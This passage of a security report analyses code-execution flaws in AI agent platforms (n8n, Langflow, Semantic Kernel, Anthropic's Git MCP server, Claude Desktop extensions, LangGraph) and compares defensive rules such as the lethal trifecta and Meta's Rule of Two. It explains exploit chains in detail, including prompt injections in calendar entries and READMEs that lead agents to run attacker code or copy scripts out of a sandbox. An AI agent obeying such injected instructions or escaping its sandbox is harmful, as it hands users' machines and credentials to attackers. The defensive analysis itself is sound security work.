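n8n eventually stopped relying on the filter alone. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, a page in its documentation, servers from version 2.35.0 onwards run expressions by default in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. Each expression gets at most five seconds and 128 MiB of memory unless the operator changes the limits. The old engine is still available under the name "legacy", and n8n plans to deprecate it.

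Two flaws from September 2026 arose because expressions in n8n's legacy engine shared JavaScript's standard functions with the code that was supposed to control them. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* describes how an expression could replace JSON.stringify(), which n8n later used to put quotation marks around text before inserting it into generated code. The replacement returned code without quotation marks, and n8n ran it. n8n fixed this by keeping a private copy of the original function. The new default engine didn't have the flaw.

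The other attack overwrote the filter itself. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* explains that n8n kept the function that checked property names where expressions could overwrite it. After replacing that function, an expression could use `constructor`.

The editor, which previews an expression's result, still uses the legacy engine by default. The editor runs in the user's browser, so an expression that escapes there can't open the server's files. It could still interfere with the user's logged-in n8n page, and n8n strongly recommends changing the setting.

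### Are workflow editors already trusted?

Every n8n flaw described here requires an account that can create or edit workflows. n8n advises administrators who can't upgrade immediately to give that permission only to people they fully trust. This advice doesn't show that current editors are already trusted, or that an escape gives them nothing new.

This is partly right. Before version 2.0, n8n enabled the nodes that run system commands by default, so an editor on a server with default settings could run a program by adding one of those nodes, without any tricks involving `with`. Someone who runs n8n alone on their own computer also gains nothing by attacking it.

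The argument is much weaker when several people share a server. n8n stores passwords and access keys for every service it connects to, and encrypts them with a key that the server needs in order to work. After escaping the filter, Pillar Security could read that key and decrypt every credential in the database, including those for cloud accounts and AI providers. A company might reasonably let someone in marketing edit the workflow that sorts customer enquiries without trusting them with the password to the payroll database.

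n8n's cloud service has customers from different companies. Pillar Security found that its attack worked there and let it see internal services, including one for managing secrets. It warns that an attacker might have been able to reach other customers' data, but it doesn't report doing so itself, and some of the service's other protections held. n8n replaced its secrets when it released the first fix.

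Attackers can also gain an editor's access by stealing a password, and in some versions of n8n they could bypass the login. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* describes how an attacker could combine a login bypass, CVE-2026-21858, with a separate flaw that normally required an account. An honest editor can also bring in hostile code by importing a workflow shared by a stranger, which is how Nguyen's demonstration begins. Pillar Security's demonstration hid the attack in an expression that appeared to calculate how promising a sales lead was, and few people would read such an expression closely before importing it.

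CVE-2025-68613 is on CISA's list, which suggests that requiring an account didn't stop attackers. n8n's developers spent a year repairing the filter, so they evidently don't consider editors fully trusted.

Pillar Security advises anyone who ran an affected version to replace the encryption key and every credential stored in n8n, because stolen credentials can still work after an upgrade. It also suggests running AI workflows on a separate n8n server. That would limit the damage from escapes nobody has found yet, because an attacker who took over one server would get only the credentials stored there.

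## Langflow, where checking code meant running it

Langflow, like Flowise and n8n, is a visual builder for agents. Its users connect components to make a flow, such as a chatbot that searches a company's documents before it answers. Each component is Python code that users can edit. Langflow lets any logged-in user run Python with the server's permissions, whereas n8n tried to isolate users' code from the rest of the server.

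In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025), of the security company Horizon3.ai, calls this "remote code execution as a feature". Sunkavally therefore found four earlier Langflow CVEs questionable, because they seemed to assume that the attacker had a password or that the operator had turned off the login. Within minutes of opening the source code, Sunkavally found a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-3248, which let someone without a password run code even on a server that required a login.

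Attackers can exploit most of Langflow's flaws without deceiving a model. They send Python to the server, and the server passes it to exec().

### Code that runs when Python defines a function

Langflow has a web address that checks a component's code for mistakes while the user is editing it. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could use this address without logging in. It worked in four steps:

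1. Langflow parsed the submitted text into a syntax tree.
2. It picked out the import statements and function definitions and ignored everything else.
3. It loaded each imported module to see whether the module existed.
4. It compiled each function definition and passed it to exec().

The developers presumably thought the last step was harmless, because defining a function doesn't run the code inside it. For example, these two lines print nothing:

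```python
def greet():
    print("hello")
```

Python creates the function, stores it under the name `greet` and runs the second line only when somebody calls `greet()`. But a definition can also contain code outside the function's body. One place for it is a default argument, a value that Python uses if the caller doesn't supply one:

```python
def greet(word=print("hello")):
    pass
```

This prints "hello" even if nobody calls the function. Python works out the default value when it creates the function, so it evaluates whatever follows the equals sign.

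A decorator, a line beginning with `@` above a function, has the same effect. Programmers use decorators to add behaviour to a function, such as a check that the user has logged in.

```python
def announce(function):
    print("hello")
    return function

@announce
def greet():
    pass
```

This also prints "hello" without a call to `greet()`, because Python applies the decorator as soon as it has created the function. Any expression can follow the `@`, including one that calls a built-in function.

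Sunkavally first tried to overwrite the names of existing functions, which didn't work, and then noticed that a function definition in the syntax tree includes its decorators. After the CVE was published, another researcher released an attack that used default arguments. Langflow also sent error messages back to whoever had submitted the code, so an attacker could raise an error containing stolen information. One of Sunkavally's examples returned the administrator's username and password this way.

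### Parsing, compiling and executing

Langflow didn't need exec() to check for syntax errors, because Python can parse and compile submitted code without running it. Parsing checks the text against Python's grammar and produces the syntax tree. Compiling turns the tree into instructions for Python's interpreter and catches some mistakes that the parser misses, such as `def add(x, x)`, which uses the same argument name twice.

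Executing code carries out its instructions. For a function definition, this means evaluating the decorators and default arguments and then creating the function. This catches a few mistakes that compiling misses, such as a misspelled variable name in a default argument. But to catch them this way, the server also has to run any other code in the decorators and default arguments.

### Why a login was only a partial repair

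Langflow's developers had long known about the problem. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* traces it to July 2023, when a GitHub user called Lyutoon reported that default arguments could run code through the validation address. Another user proposed a fix in November 2024, but it would have broken existing features and nobody finished it. Horizon3.ai reported the decorator attack in February 2025. In March, the developers put the address behind a login, a change they released in version 1.3.0, but they left the exec() call in place.

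This repair was reasonable if only trusted people could log in. Sunkavally pointed out that ordinary users could still gain an administrator's powers through the address, but that they could already do so by editing a component.

However, Langflow logged people in automatically by default. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how the server gave an administrator's token to anyone on the network who asked. A token is a string that proves a request comes from a logged-in user. A stranger could get the token with one request and send code to the validation address with the next. This attack doesn't work if the operator has turned off automatic login, as Horizon3.ai believed most operators of internet-facing servers had.

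Attackers soon started using CVE-2025-3248. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) reports scans for the flaw two days after the first exploits appeared on April 9, 2025. About 470 Langflow servers were on the public internet in early May, but nobody knew how many had the update. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5.

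### Three weaknesses in a chain

Obsidian Security found a way around the login that worked even when the operator had turned off automatic login. The victim only had to have a current Langflow session and open a malicious web page. The attack, CVE-2025-34291, combined three weaknesses, all in Langflow itself:

1. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's replies, but a server can relax this rule through settings called CORS (cross-origin resource sharing). Langflow relaxed it for every website, even for requests that carried the user's cookies.
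2. A Langflow user's browser held a refresh cookie, which it could exchange for a new token. Langflow allowed browsers to send this cookie with requests from other websites and didn't check whether the user had intended the request.
3. The validation address still ran code for anyone with a token.

The malicious page requested a new token from Langflow, and the victim's browser attached the refresh cookie, which lasted up to a week. Because of the CORS settings, the page could read the token in the reply. It then used the token to send Python to the validation address. A company firewall didn't necessarily help, because the requests came from the victim's browser, which could reach servers inside the company's network.

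The CORS settings looked harmless apart from the refresh cookie, which Langflow's developers had overlooked. Browsers didn't attach Langflow's main login cookie to most requests from other websites, and since version 1.5 most of Langflow's addresses had also required a token or key that browsers don't add automatically.

Obsidian Security reported the chain on July 29, 2025. Langflow's developers proposed a change the same day, but it affected only Langflow's browser code, and the server controls this cookie. Version 1.6.0 let operators choose which websites could connect but kept the unsafe default. Obsidian suspects the developers feared breaking installations whose interface and server run on different sites. Obsidian published its report on December 5, while the default settings were still vulnerable. Version 1.7.0 fixed the chain, according to Fidelis Security. Obsidian's report describes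 the planned changes as safer defaults for CORS and the cookie. These stop a web page from stealing the token but don't change what the validation address does when it receives one.

### Shared flows that accepted a stranger's code

Langflow users can share a flow through a link so that other people can chat with it. The server has a separate address for building these public flows, which requires no login because visitors may not have accounts.

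A visitor's request should only have identified the flow and supplied a message. But if the request also contained a complete flow, Langflow built that flow instead of the stored one. *Агент ноль-ноль-дырка. Разбираем CVE в популярном ИИ-инструменте Langflow* (2026), an analysis in the Russian magazine Xakep.ru, describes this as convenient for debugging. Accepting flows this way also let a stranger supply components containing arbitrary Python.

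Langflow runs a component's code through exec() while it builds the flow. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, explains that even ordinary assignments are executed at this stage. A line such as `greeting = print("hello")` would print the word before the flow started, so an attacker didn't need a decorator or a default argument. The attacker did need the identifier of a public flow, which they could get from a shared link. If automatic login was on, they could also log in as an administrator and create a public flow.

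Aviral Srivastava reported this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, in February 2026. In The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), Srivastava explains that requiring a login would have broken the feature. The recommended fix was to stop accepting flows from visitors, so that a public link ran only what its owner had saved. Xakep.ru's analysis confirms that the developers made this change. The exec() call remains, but the person who built the flow now decides what it runs.

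### Sysdig's honeypots

The cloud security company Sysdig set up honeypots within hours of the advisory to study how attackers used the flaw. Honeypots are deliberately vulnerable servers, like VulnCheck's canaries. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a group of them running Langflow on several cloud providers in different regions.

The advisory appeared on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. The first attack on a honeypot came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. Over the 48 hours after the advisory, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses, in three phases:

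- **Hours 20 to 21.** Four addresses sent the same code, which checked which user account Langflow was running under and reported the answer to an outside server. They used an automated scanner called nuclei.
- **Hours 21 to 24.** Attackers with their own Python scripts began exploring. One listed the server's folders, read its file of user accounts and tried to download another program.
- **Hours 24 to 30.** One address collected the server's environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and read the files that usually hold passwords and access keys.

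The six addresses probably belonged to fewer than six attackers. Sysdig thinks one person controlled the four scanning addresses. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so a single person probably controlled both, although two attackers could have shared the same tools.

The 20-hour figure is good evidence that operators had less than a day to respond. The real gap may have been shorter, because Sysdig set up its honeypots after the advisory and could only see attacks on its own machines. Sysdig stresses that no exploit code was public at the time and concludes that attackers worked from the advisory. They may also have drawn on *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026), which five weeks earlier, on February 10, had described what appears to be the same flaw and outlined a request that would exploit it.

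Honeypots can't show how many real servers attackers broke into. A real server may be behind a firewall or have no public flow, and a honeypot has no customers whose data an attacker could steal. Sysdig writes that the stolen credentials gave access to connected databases, but the attacks it describes in detail were all on its own honeypots. Real servers probably received the same requests, since a scanner that tries thousands of addresses can't easily avoid honeypots. CISA added the flaw to its list on March 25.

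Sysdig later watched one attacker combine this flaw with another, CVE-2026-55255, which let a logged-in user run someone else's flow by supplying its identifier. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), the attacker sent those flows a prompt asking them to leak their API keys. On a single server, CVE-2026-55255 gives an attacker nothing that CVE-2026-33017 doesn't already give. It is more useful to an attacker on a hosted service that runs each customer's code in a separate sandbox, because the victim's flow runs in the victim's sandbox with the victim's credentials.

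There is some evidence of harm outside honeypots. CISA's entry for the 2025 validation flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), lists the flaw as used in ransomware attacks. In July 2026, more than a year after the login repair, Cashdollar's *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (2026) reported that attackers were using the same flaw to install software that floods other websites with traffic. But the request Cashdollar reproduces would probably have failed, because it puts its command in an ordinary statement, and the validator Sunkavally examined ignored everything except imports and function definitions. Counts of attempted attacks may therefore include some that couldn't have worked on any version.

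### The validator stops running code

Security researchers kept reporting the exec() call in the validation address. Researchers at Trend Micro submitted it in July 2025 through the company's Zero Day Initiative, which passes such findings to software developers. The initiative asked about progress in September and for a fix in October, and published the still-unfixed flaw as CVE-2026-0770 on January 9, 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026) lists restricting access to Langflow as the only mitigation.

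Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* dates the first attacks to June 27 and counts more than 220 attempts from 64 addresses before CISA listed the flaw on July 21. A closely related record, OSV's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), covers the code submitted to the same endpoint. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting that flaw too by September.

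Resecurity and Vaghela both describe the validation address as open to anyone. Vaghela's *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution* adds that the automatic login setting makes no difference. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the login check that Obsidian Security found in the code after version 1.3.0. It seems more likely that strangers got in through automatic login, as INCIBE explains. Operators needed the update anyway, because an attacker could also have got in with a stolen password.

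In version 1.10.1, three years after Lyutoon's report, Langflow's developers removed the exec() call from the validator. The validator still compiles each function definition and reports any errors, but never executes the definition. The developers also added a test that submits a function whose default argument would write a file, and checks that no file appears. Removing the call is a much stronger repair than adding a login or a filter, because it doesn't depend on who sends the code or what the code contains.

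The fix covers function definitions, but the validator apparently still loads modules to check import statements, and loading a module runs its code. Sunkavally considered this step in 2025 and concluded that an attacker would first have to put a Python file on the server, which Horizon3.ai found no way to do.

In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-93674* (2026) listed a new flaw that lets strangers run code on every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.2. Its description mentions operating-system commands, but Pentest-Tools.com's scanner entry, *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2*, attributes the flaw to "Import Code Execution". The validator's import check may therefore be the cause, although neither entry identifies the code responsible.

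Langflow made the same mistake with code written by a model. Its Agentic Assistant writes new components on request, and GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC* (2026) explains that Langflow "validated" each one by running it and creating an object from it. Anyone who could use the assistant and influence the model's answer could run code on the server. This might not matter much for a person working alone on their own computer, but on a shared server it let one user attack the others.

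### Which versions contain the fixes

Public records have given several wrong version numbers for these flaws. For CVE-2026-33017, the US government's vulnerability database and GitHub's both listed 1.8.2 as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, couldn't find the fix among that version's changes, so they tried a public exploit on it, which worked. Langflow's maintainers then confirmed that the fix was in 1.9.0, which they hadn't yet released. People who upgraded to 1.8.2 were still vulnerable while attackers were looking for servers like theirs.

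A separate advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-48519*, describes strangers running code through the same address for public flows and lists 1.9.2 as the fixed version. It may be a second record of the same flaw, but it's safer to assume that the repair in 1.9.0 was incomplete.

Records of CVE-2026-0770 list versions up to 1.7.3 as affected, which wrongly suggests that 1.8 is safe. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* reports that no patch existed as of July 27. But IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), published on July 2, covers the same exec() call under another identifier, CVE-2026-8481. It lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected and 1.10.1 as the fix. IBM now publishes Langflow's security bulletins, and the range it gives for this flaw matches the change in the code.

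| Flaw | How the attacker's code arrives | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Validation address, no login | 1.3.0 (adds a login) |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Validation address, through a victim's browser | 1.7.0 |
| CVE-2026-33873 | Code written by the Agentic Assistant | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Address for public flows | 1.9.0, or 1.9.2 to be safe |
| CVE-2026-0770, CVE-2026-8481, CVE-2026-9198 | Validation address, with a login or automatic login | 1.10.1 |
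| CVE-2026-93674 | Probably an import | Later than 1.12.2 |

OffSeq's entry for the October flaw doesn't confirm a patch, but the scanner's entry links to a change in Langflow's code that may be the fix. Operators who can't confirm that their version includes that change should keep strangers from reaching the server.

### Langflow's policy on running code

Langflow's *Security* page describes the product as a code execution platform, in which developers can run any Python with full access to the server's files and network. Langflow doesn't isolate users from one another, and its access controls are, according to the page, "designed for usability, not security enforcement". Anyone who offers Langflow to outside customers must give each of them a separate process, storage, network and database, and check logins outside Langflow.

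Under this policy, running code on the server is normal use for a logged-in user. IBM nevertheless gave CVE-2026-8481 a severity score of 9.9, although the attacker needs an account. That score is hard to reconcile with the policy, but it makes sense for operators who have restricted what users can do. Langflow has settings to turn off custom components or reserve them for administrators, but these don't protect the server if ordinary users can still run code through the validator.

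The settings that restrict custom components have also had gaps. One of IBM's *Security Bulletin* notices describes how, when custom components were restricted to administrators, the address for custom components refused ordinary users but the address for building flows accepted the same code from them. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-9135* covers a similar gap in the setting that turns custom components off, where Langflow checked a component's main code but not other fields that could hold Python. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that IBM disclosed three more flaws in August 2026. One let users get around the same setting through an eval() flaw in flow templates, and another could let strangers run code through agents that the operator had made public over A2A.

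One Langflow component tried to restrict what the code could use. By default it offered only Python's math module, but its dictionary of global names had no `__builtins__` entry, so exec() added all the built-ins. IBM lists this as CVE-2026-10561. The same misunderstanding defeated the restrictions in Langroid and Xinference.

With so many gaps, operators are better off following Langflow's documentation than relying on its settings. They should assume that anyone who can log in can run programs on the server. Vaghela reports that automatic login has been off by default in the official Docker versions (ready-made packages for running Langflow in a container) since version 1.11, which makes it harder for a stranger to become a user. Operators of older installations should turn it off themselves and keep on the server only the credentials their flows need.

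## Tools that are acceptable alone and run code together

Obsidian Security's attack on Langflow combined three weaknesses in one product. Attackers can also combine an agent's tools, some of which may have no flaw. If one tool writes files and another runs them, a developer who reviews each separately could reasonably approve both.

### How a file got out of Semantic Kernel's sandbox

Microsoft's account of its hotel finder also covers CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in the edition of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages. That edition has a tool that runs Python written by the model. The code runs in an isolated session in Microsoft's cloud, with its own files, and can't reach the host, the computer running the agent.

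Files sometimes need to cross that boundary, such as when a user supplies a spreadsheet and wants a chart back. Semantic Kernel has functions for copying files in and out of the session, and they run on the host.

Developers offer a function to the model by putting the label `[KernelFunction]`, a C# attribute, above it. Someone had mistakenly put this label on the function that copies files out, so the model received that function as a tool. One of its arguments was the file's destination on the host, and Semantic Kernel accepted any destination.

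Microsoft describes an attack in three steps:

1. An injected instruction tells the model to create a script with the code tool. The script is in the sandbox, where it can't harm the host.
2. A second instruction tells the model to copy the script into the host's Startup folder.
3. Windows runs the contents of that folder when the user next signs in, so the script runs on the host.

A tool outside the sandbox fetches the file, so the attacker doesn't have to find a flaw in the sandbox. The last step depends on the host. Linux has no Windows Startup folder, and people may rarely sign in to a server, so in either case an attacker would need to find another place from which the machine runs files.

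PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in the Python community's vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.9. CISA had found no known exploitation as of February 9, 2026, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026).

### The attack as a graph

A small graph makes this kind of attack easier to see. Its nodes are places where data can lie, and its arrows are tools that move data from one place to another. An agent is in danger if a path leads from something an attacker can write to something that a computer will execute. If the injected instructions are on a web page, the graph for Semantic Kernel looks like this:

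```text
web page (an attacker can write here)
    |
    |  tool that reads web pages
    v
model's context
    |
    |  tool that runs Python in the sandbox
    v
file in the sandbox
    |
    |  function that copies files out
    v
Startup folder on the host (Windows runs what is here)
```

Each arrow has an ordinary use, and the attack needs all of them. In most graphs like this one, the model's context connects the tools, so an agent has a complete attack path once it has one tool that reads text from strangers and another that runs programs on the host.

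Semantic Kernel's developers removed the `[KernelFunction]` attribute from the copying function in version 1.71.0. The function still exists, but the model no longer receives it as a tool, so an injected instruction can't make the model call it to complete the last step of the attack. Microsoft says the change "breaks the entire attack chain", which is true of this attack.

A developer could let the model choose the destination again by writing a new tool that calls the function. Microsoft therefore added a second protection, which works out the full path of the destination and compares it with a list of permitted folders. The model can then choose only destinations inside those folders, which is enough as long as nothing runs files from them.

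In both the .NET and Python editions, the function that copies files into the sandbox accepted any file on the host. An injected instruction could have made the agent copy passwords or access keys into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read them. Microsoft describes the new checks on uploads as "opt-in", so developers have to turn them on.

PyPA lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.3 as affected, presumably because of the upload problem. Python users need 1.39.4 anyway, because it fixes the search filter that turned a city name into code. Developers who can't upgrade can write a function invocation filter that rejects any file path not on an approved list.

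### Anthropic's Git server and a tool that writes files

Programmers use Git to keep a history of a project's files, in a folder known as a repository. Anthropic publishes an official MCP server that lets agents use Git. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by a company that secures AI agents, describes three flaws in it:

- The tool for creating repositories accepted any folder on the computer (CVE-2025-68143).
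- The tool for comparing versions passed its argument to Git unchecked, so an attacker could overwrite a file, usually with nothing (CVE-2025-68144).
- Users could configure the server for a single repository, but it accepted requests for others (CVE-2025-68145).

With these flaws alone, injected text in a project's README file could make an agent destroy files or read private ones into the model's context. To run code, Cyata also needed a tool that could write arbitrary files. Many programmers had one, either Anthropic's filesystem server or the file-writing feature of their code editor.

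Cyata first considered Git hooks, which are programs that Git runs at certain moments, such as before it saves a change. Hooks didn't work because they run only if their files are marked as executable, and neither file-writing tool could mark them.

Git also has filters, which convert files as they enter or leave a repository. A repository's settings file can name a command to use as a filter, and Git runs that command even if no file is marked as executable. In Cyata's attack, the agent created a repository, used the other tool to write a filter into the repository's settings file, and then ran Git to add a file, which triggered the attacker's command.

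In the graph, the path goes from the README to the model's context, then to the settings file, and Git executes the command in that file. Someone reviewing the servers separately would see a filesystem tool that writes text and a Git tool that adds files to a repository, and might not know that adding a file can run a command.

The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) reports that a call to create a repository triggered the code. In Cyata's own account, which is more reliable, that call comes first and adding a file then runs the command.

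Cyata first reported the missing path checks on June 24, 2025, as a way to read private files. Anthropic marked the report "informative" the next day. Cyata reported the code execution attack on July 6, and Anthropic reopened the report later that month and accepted it in September. The first report had included the missing check on new repositories, but the flaw seemed much more serious once Cyata combined it with a tool that writes files.

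According to GitLab, the repair came in two releases. Version 2025.9.25 removed the tool for creating repositories, because the server was meant to work only on existing ones. Version 2025.12.18 made the server check each requested path against the configured repository and fixed the comparison tool.

These changes stop the attack as Cyata described it. But if the filesystem server can write inside a repository that the Git server is allowed to use, an attacker could apparently put a filter in that repository's existing settings. This would work even if neither server had a flaw. Cyata advises users to check which MCP servers they run together, which is still good advice after the update.

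### A calendar entry that ran a program

The security company LayerX demonstrated a shorter path to remote code execution in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. Claude Desktop's extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, they run with the user's full permissions and no sandbox.

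In the demonstration, Claude had access to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run programs. A calendar entry called "Task Management" contained instructions to download code from a public repository and run its build file. A build file lists the steps for turning source code into a finished program, and those steps can include any command. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude carried out both instructions.

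The graph has only two arrows, one from the calendar to the model's context and one from that context to the program runner. Both tools worked as designed.

LayerX gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10 and called it "zero-click", although the user had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. LayerX says the attack works reliably but doesn't give a success rate. It also says more than 10,000 users are affected, but not how many of them had installed both a calendar connection and a program runner, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible without showing how many people are exposed to it.

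According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic declined to change anything, saying the problem is outside its threat model, the attacks it tries to defend against. Users choose which extensions to install, and the attack works only if they have also let those extensions run without asking. Anthropic recommends the same caution as with any other third-party software.

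Anthropic has a point, because a program runner isn't defective when it runs programs. But someone who lets Claude run programs without asking permission probably expects it to do so for their own requests, and may not realise that the text of a calendar entry can also make Claude run a program. Anthropic's answer also leaves users to work out what their extensions can do together, which is harder than judging each one alone.

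The Git server received CVEs because it didn't enforce its own limits. In the calendar case, nobody could point to a faulty component, so it isn't clear who should have fixed the problem. Roy Paz of LayerX argues for a "shared responsibility" model that would specify who secures each part of an AI system.

### LangGraph's forged checkpoint

Two parts of a framework can combine in the same way, without a model choosing the steps. LangGraph, an extension of LangChain for agents that need memory, saves a checkpoint after each step so that an agent can resume later. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes how an attacker could combine a flaw in how LangGraph searches these checkpoints with a flaw in how it loads them.

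The first flaw, CVE-2025-67644, was an SQL injection. An application can search its checkpoints by field, for example to find those where `user_id` is "alice". When LangGraph stored checkpoints in SQLite, it correctly sent the value "alice" separately from the SQL command but pasted the field name into the command itself. Anyone who could choose the field name could therefore change the command.

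The second, CVE-2026-28277, was in the way LangGraph turned a saved checkpoint back into Python objects. LangGraph used msgpack, a compact data format, and extended it to handle objects that msgpack can't represent. A saved object could name a Python module, a function in it and an argument, and LangGraph loaded the module and called the function. The call could rebuild a date, but it could also run a system command. Like a pickle file, a checkpoint could therefore run code without a call to eval() or exec().

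An attacker could combine the two by searching for checkpoints using a field name crafted to make the database add a forged row to its results. LangGraph would then load that row as a real checkpoint and call the function named in it.

The two official GitHub advisories assess these flaws separately. *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) gives the injection a score of 7.3, mainly because it exposes data. *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) rates the unsafe loading as moderate because an attacker would first need permission to change the stored checkpoints. It adds that LangGraph's developers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing installations.

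Porat's attack didn't need that permission, because the forged row existed only in the search results and was never in the database. LangGraph's developers had fixed the injection in December 2025, three months before the second advisory, so the statement may have been true of up-to-date installations. It wasn't true of the others, and Porat had reported both flaws on the same day in November.

The attack also required an application that let users choose the search fields and stored its checkpoints in SQLite. LangChain's own hosting service uses a different database and wasn't vulnerable. LangGraph's storage for the Redis database had a similar injection flaw, which the developers fixed in February 2026.

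Fixing the injection broke the attack chain, but the fix to the loading code is weaker. LangGraph 1.0.10 added an allowlist of types a checkpoint may contain, but enforces it only if the operator turns on strict mode. By default, LangGraph logs a warning about an unlisted type and loads it anyway. If someone finds another way to supply a forged checkpoint, the code in it could still run on a server with the default settings. Operators should turn on strict mode if their agents work with it.

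### Why reviewing tools one at a time falls short

A developer can review ten tools one at a time in ten steps, but an attacker can combine them. The order of the calls matters, because copying a script out of the sandbox does nothing if the script isn't there yet. Ten tools therefore give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences of three different tools.

Even these figures are too low, because an agent can use the same tool more than once. Cyata's attack, for example, wrote four files. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul found a way to leak information using only Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool was allowed to follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to reveal the user's name by following the links that spelled it. Anthropic has since stopped the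 tool from following such links.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools from MCP servers for capabilities that an attacker could use to steal private data. It classed 5,666, or 46%, as potentially risky. Only two had all three capabilities that the theft required. A reviewer who looked only for tools that could carry out the whole attack would have found those two and missed the combinations that thousands of others made possible. The study concerns data theft, so the percentages may differ for code execution.

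Instead of examining all 720 sequences, a developer can draw a graph with arrows showing where each tool gets its data and where it puts its results, then follow the arrows from the places that strangers can write to. An eleventh tool would add 270 sequences, but the developer would only have to add its arrows to the graph and follow them again.

The graph is hard to draw correctly. Semantic Kernel's developers didn't know that the model could use the copying function, so they would have left out the most important arrow. A developer who didn't know about Git's filters would have marked the settings file as ordinary text.

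### Three proposed rules

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent three things at once: private data, content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises removing at least one of the three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on that idea. It allows an agent no more than two of the following properties in one session:

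- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

The third proposal is to have software look for dangerous sequences of tool use. Invariant Labs (2025), part of the security company Snyk, calls its version toxic flow analysis. It builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool with properties such as how far its data can be trusted and whether it could send information out, then scores the sequences that could cause harm. The company released an early version in MCP-scan, which examines the MCP servers installed on a computer.

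The table gives a judgement of how each proposal would have fared in the four cases.

| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Flow analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel | Could miss it | Only if the developer knew the model could write to the host | Probably, if it covered the framework's own tools |
| Git and filesystem servers | Could miss it | Yes, if the person supervising refused | Only if it treated Git's settings as executable |
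| Calendar entry | Would warn of it | Yes, if the person supervising refused | Probably |
| LangGraph | No | No | Not from a list of the agent's tools |

LangGraph is the exception because the attacker used the application's search function and didn't need to influence a model. Developers have to find that kind of chain by following data through the framework's own code.

### The trifecta covers theft, and code execution needs less

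The Semantic Kernel attack works on an agent that has no private data and no tool for sending messages. It needs only untrusted text and a way to write to the host. Once the attacker's script is running there, it may be able to read the user's files and connect to the internet, which would supply the two missing parts of the trifecta.

The calendar agent had all three parts from the start, so it broke Willison's rule. Willison generally recommends cutting off an agent's means of sending data out, because this reduces its usefulness least, but that might not have helped here. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting the network requests that ChatGPT can make. A similar limit would have stopped Claude from downloading LayerX's code, but an attacker could have written a short program in the calendar entry itself. To prevent code execution, the user would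 have needed to remove the program runner or keep strangers' text away from it.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepts that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's rule because it also counts changes that an agent can make. Willison soon objected on Hacker News (simonw, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) as "safe", although the two can do harm without access to private data. Meta's researchers agreed and reworded the diagram.

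The objection applies to Semantic Kernel. A developer who thought the agent's code could affect only the sandbox would have counted two properties, A and C, and concluded that the agent could run unsupervised. Meta gives a similar example of an acceptable A and C design, a research assistant whose browser runs in a restrictive sandbox. The design is reasonable if the sandbox has no other way out, but the rule doesn't help developers check that.

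Meta's limit also applies to a single session, because a new session starts with an empty context. But files and database records remain. An agent could save an attacker's script in one session and run it in the next, while reading only trusted text. A developer who relies on new sessions also has to treat anything an earlier session saved as untrusted.

### What the rules would forbid

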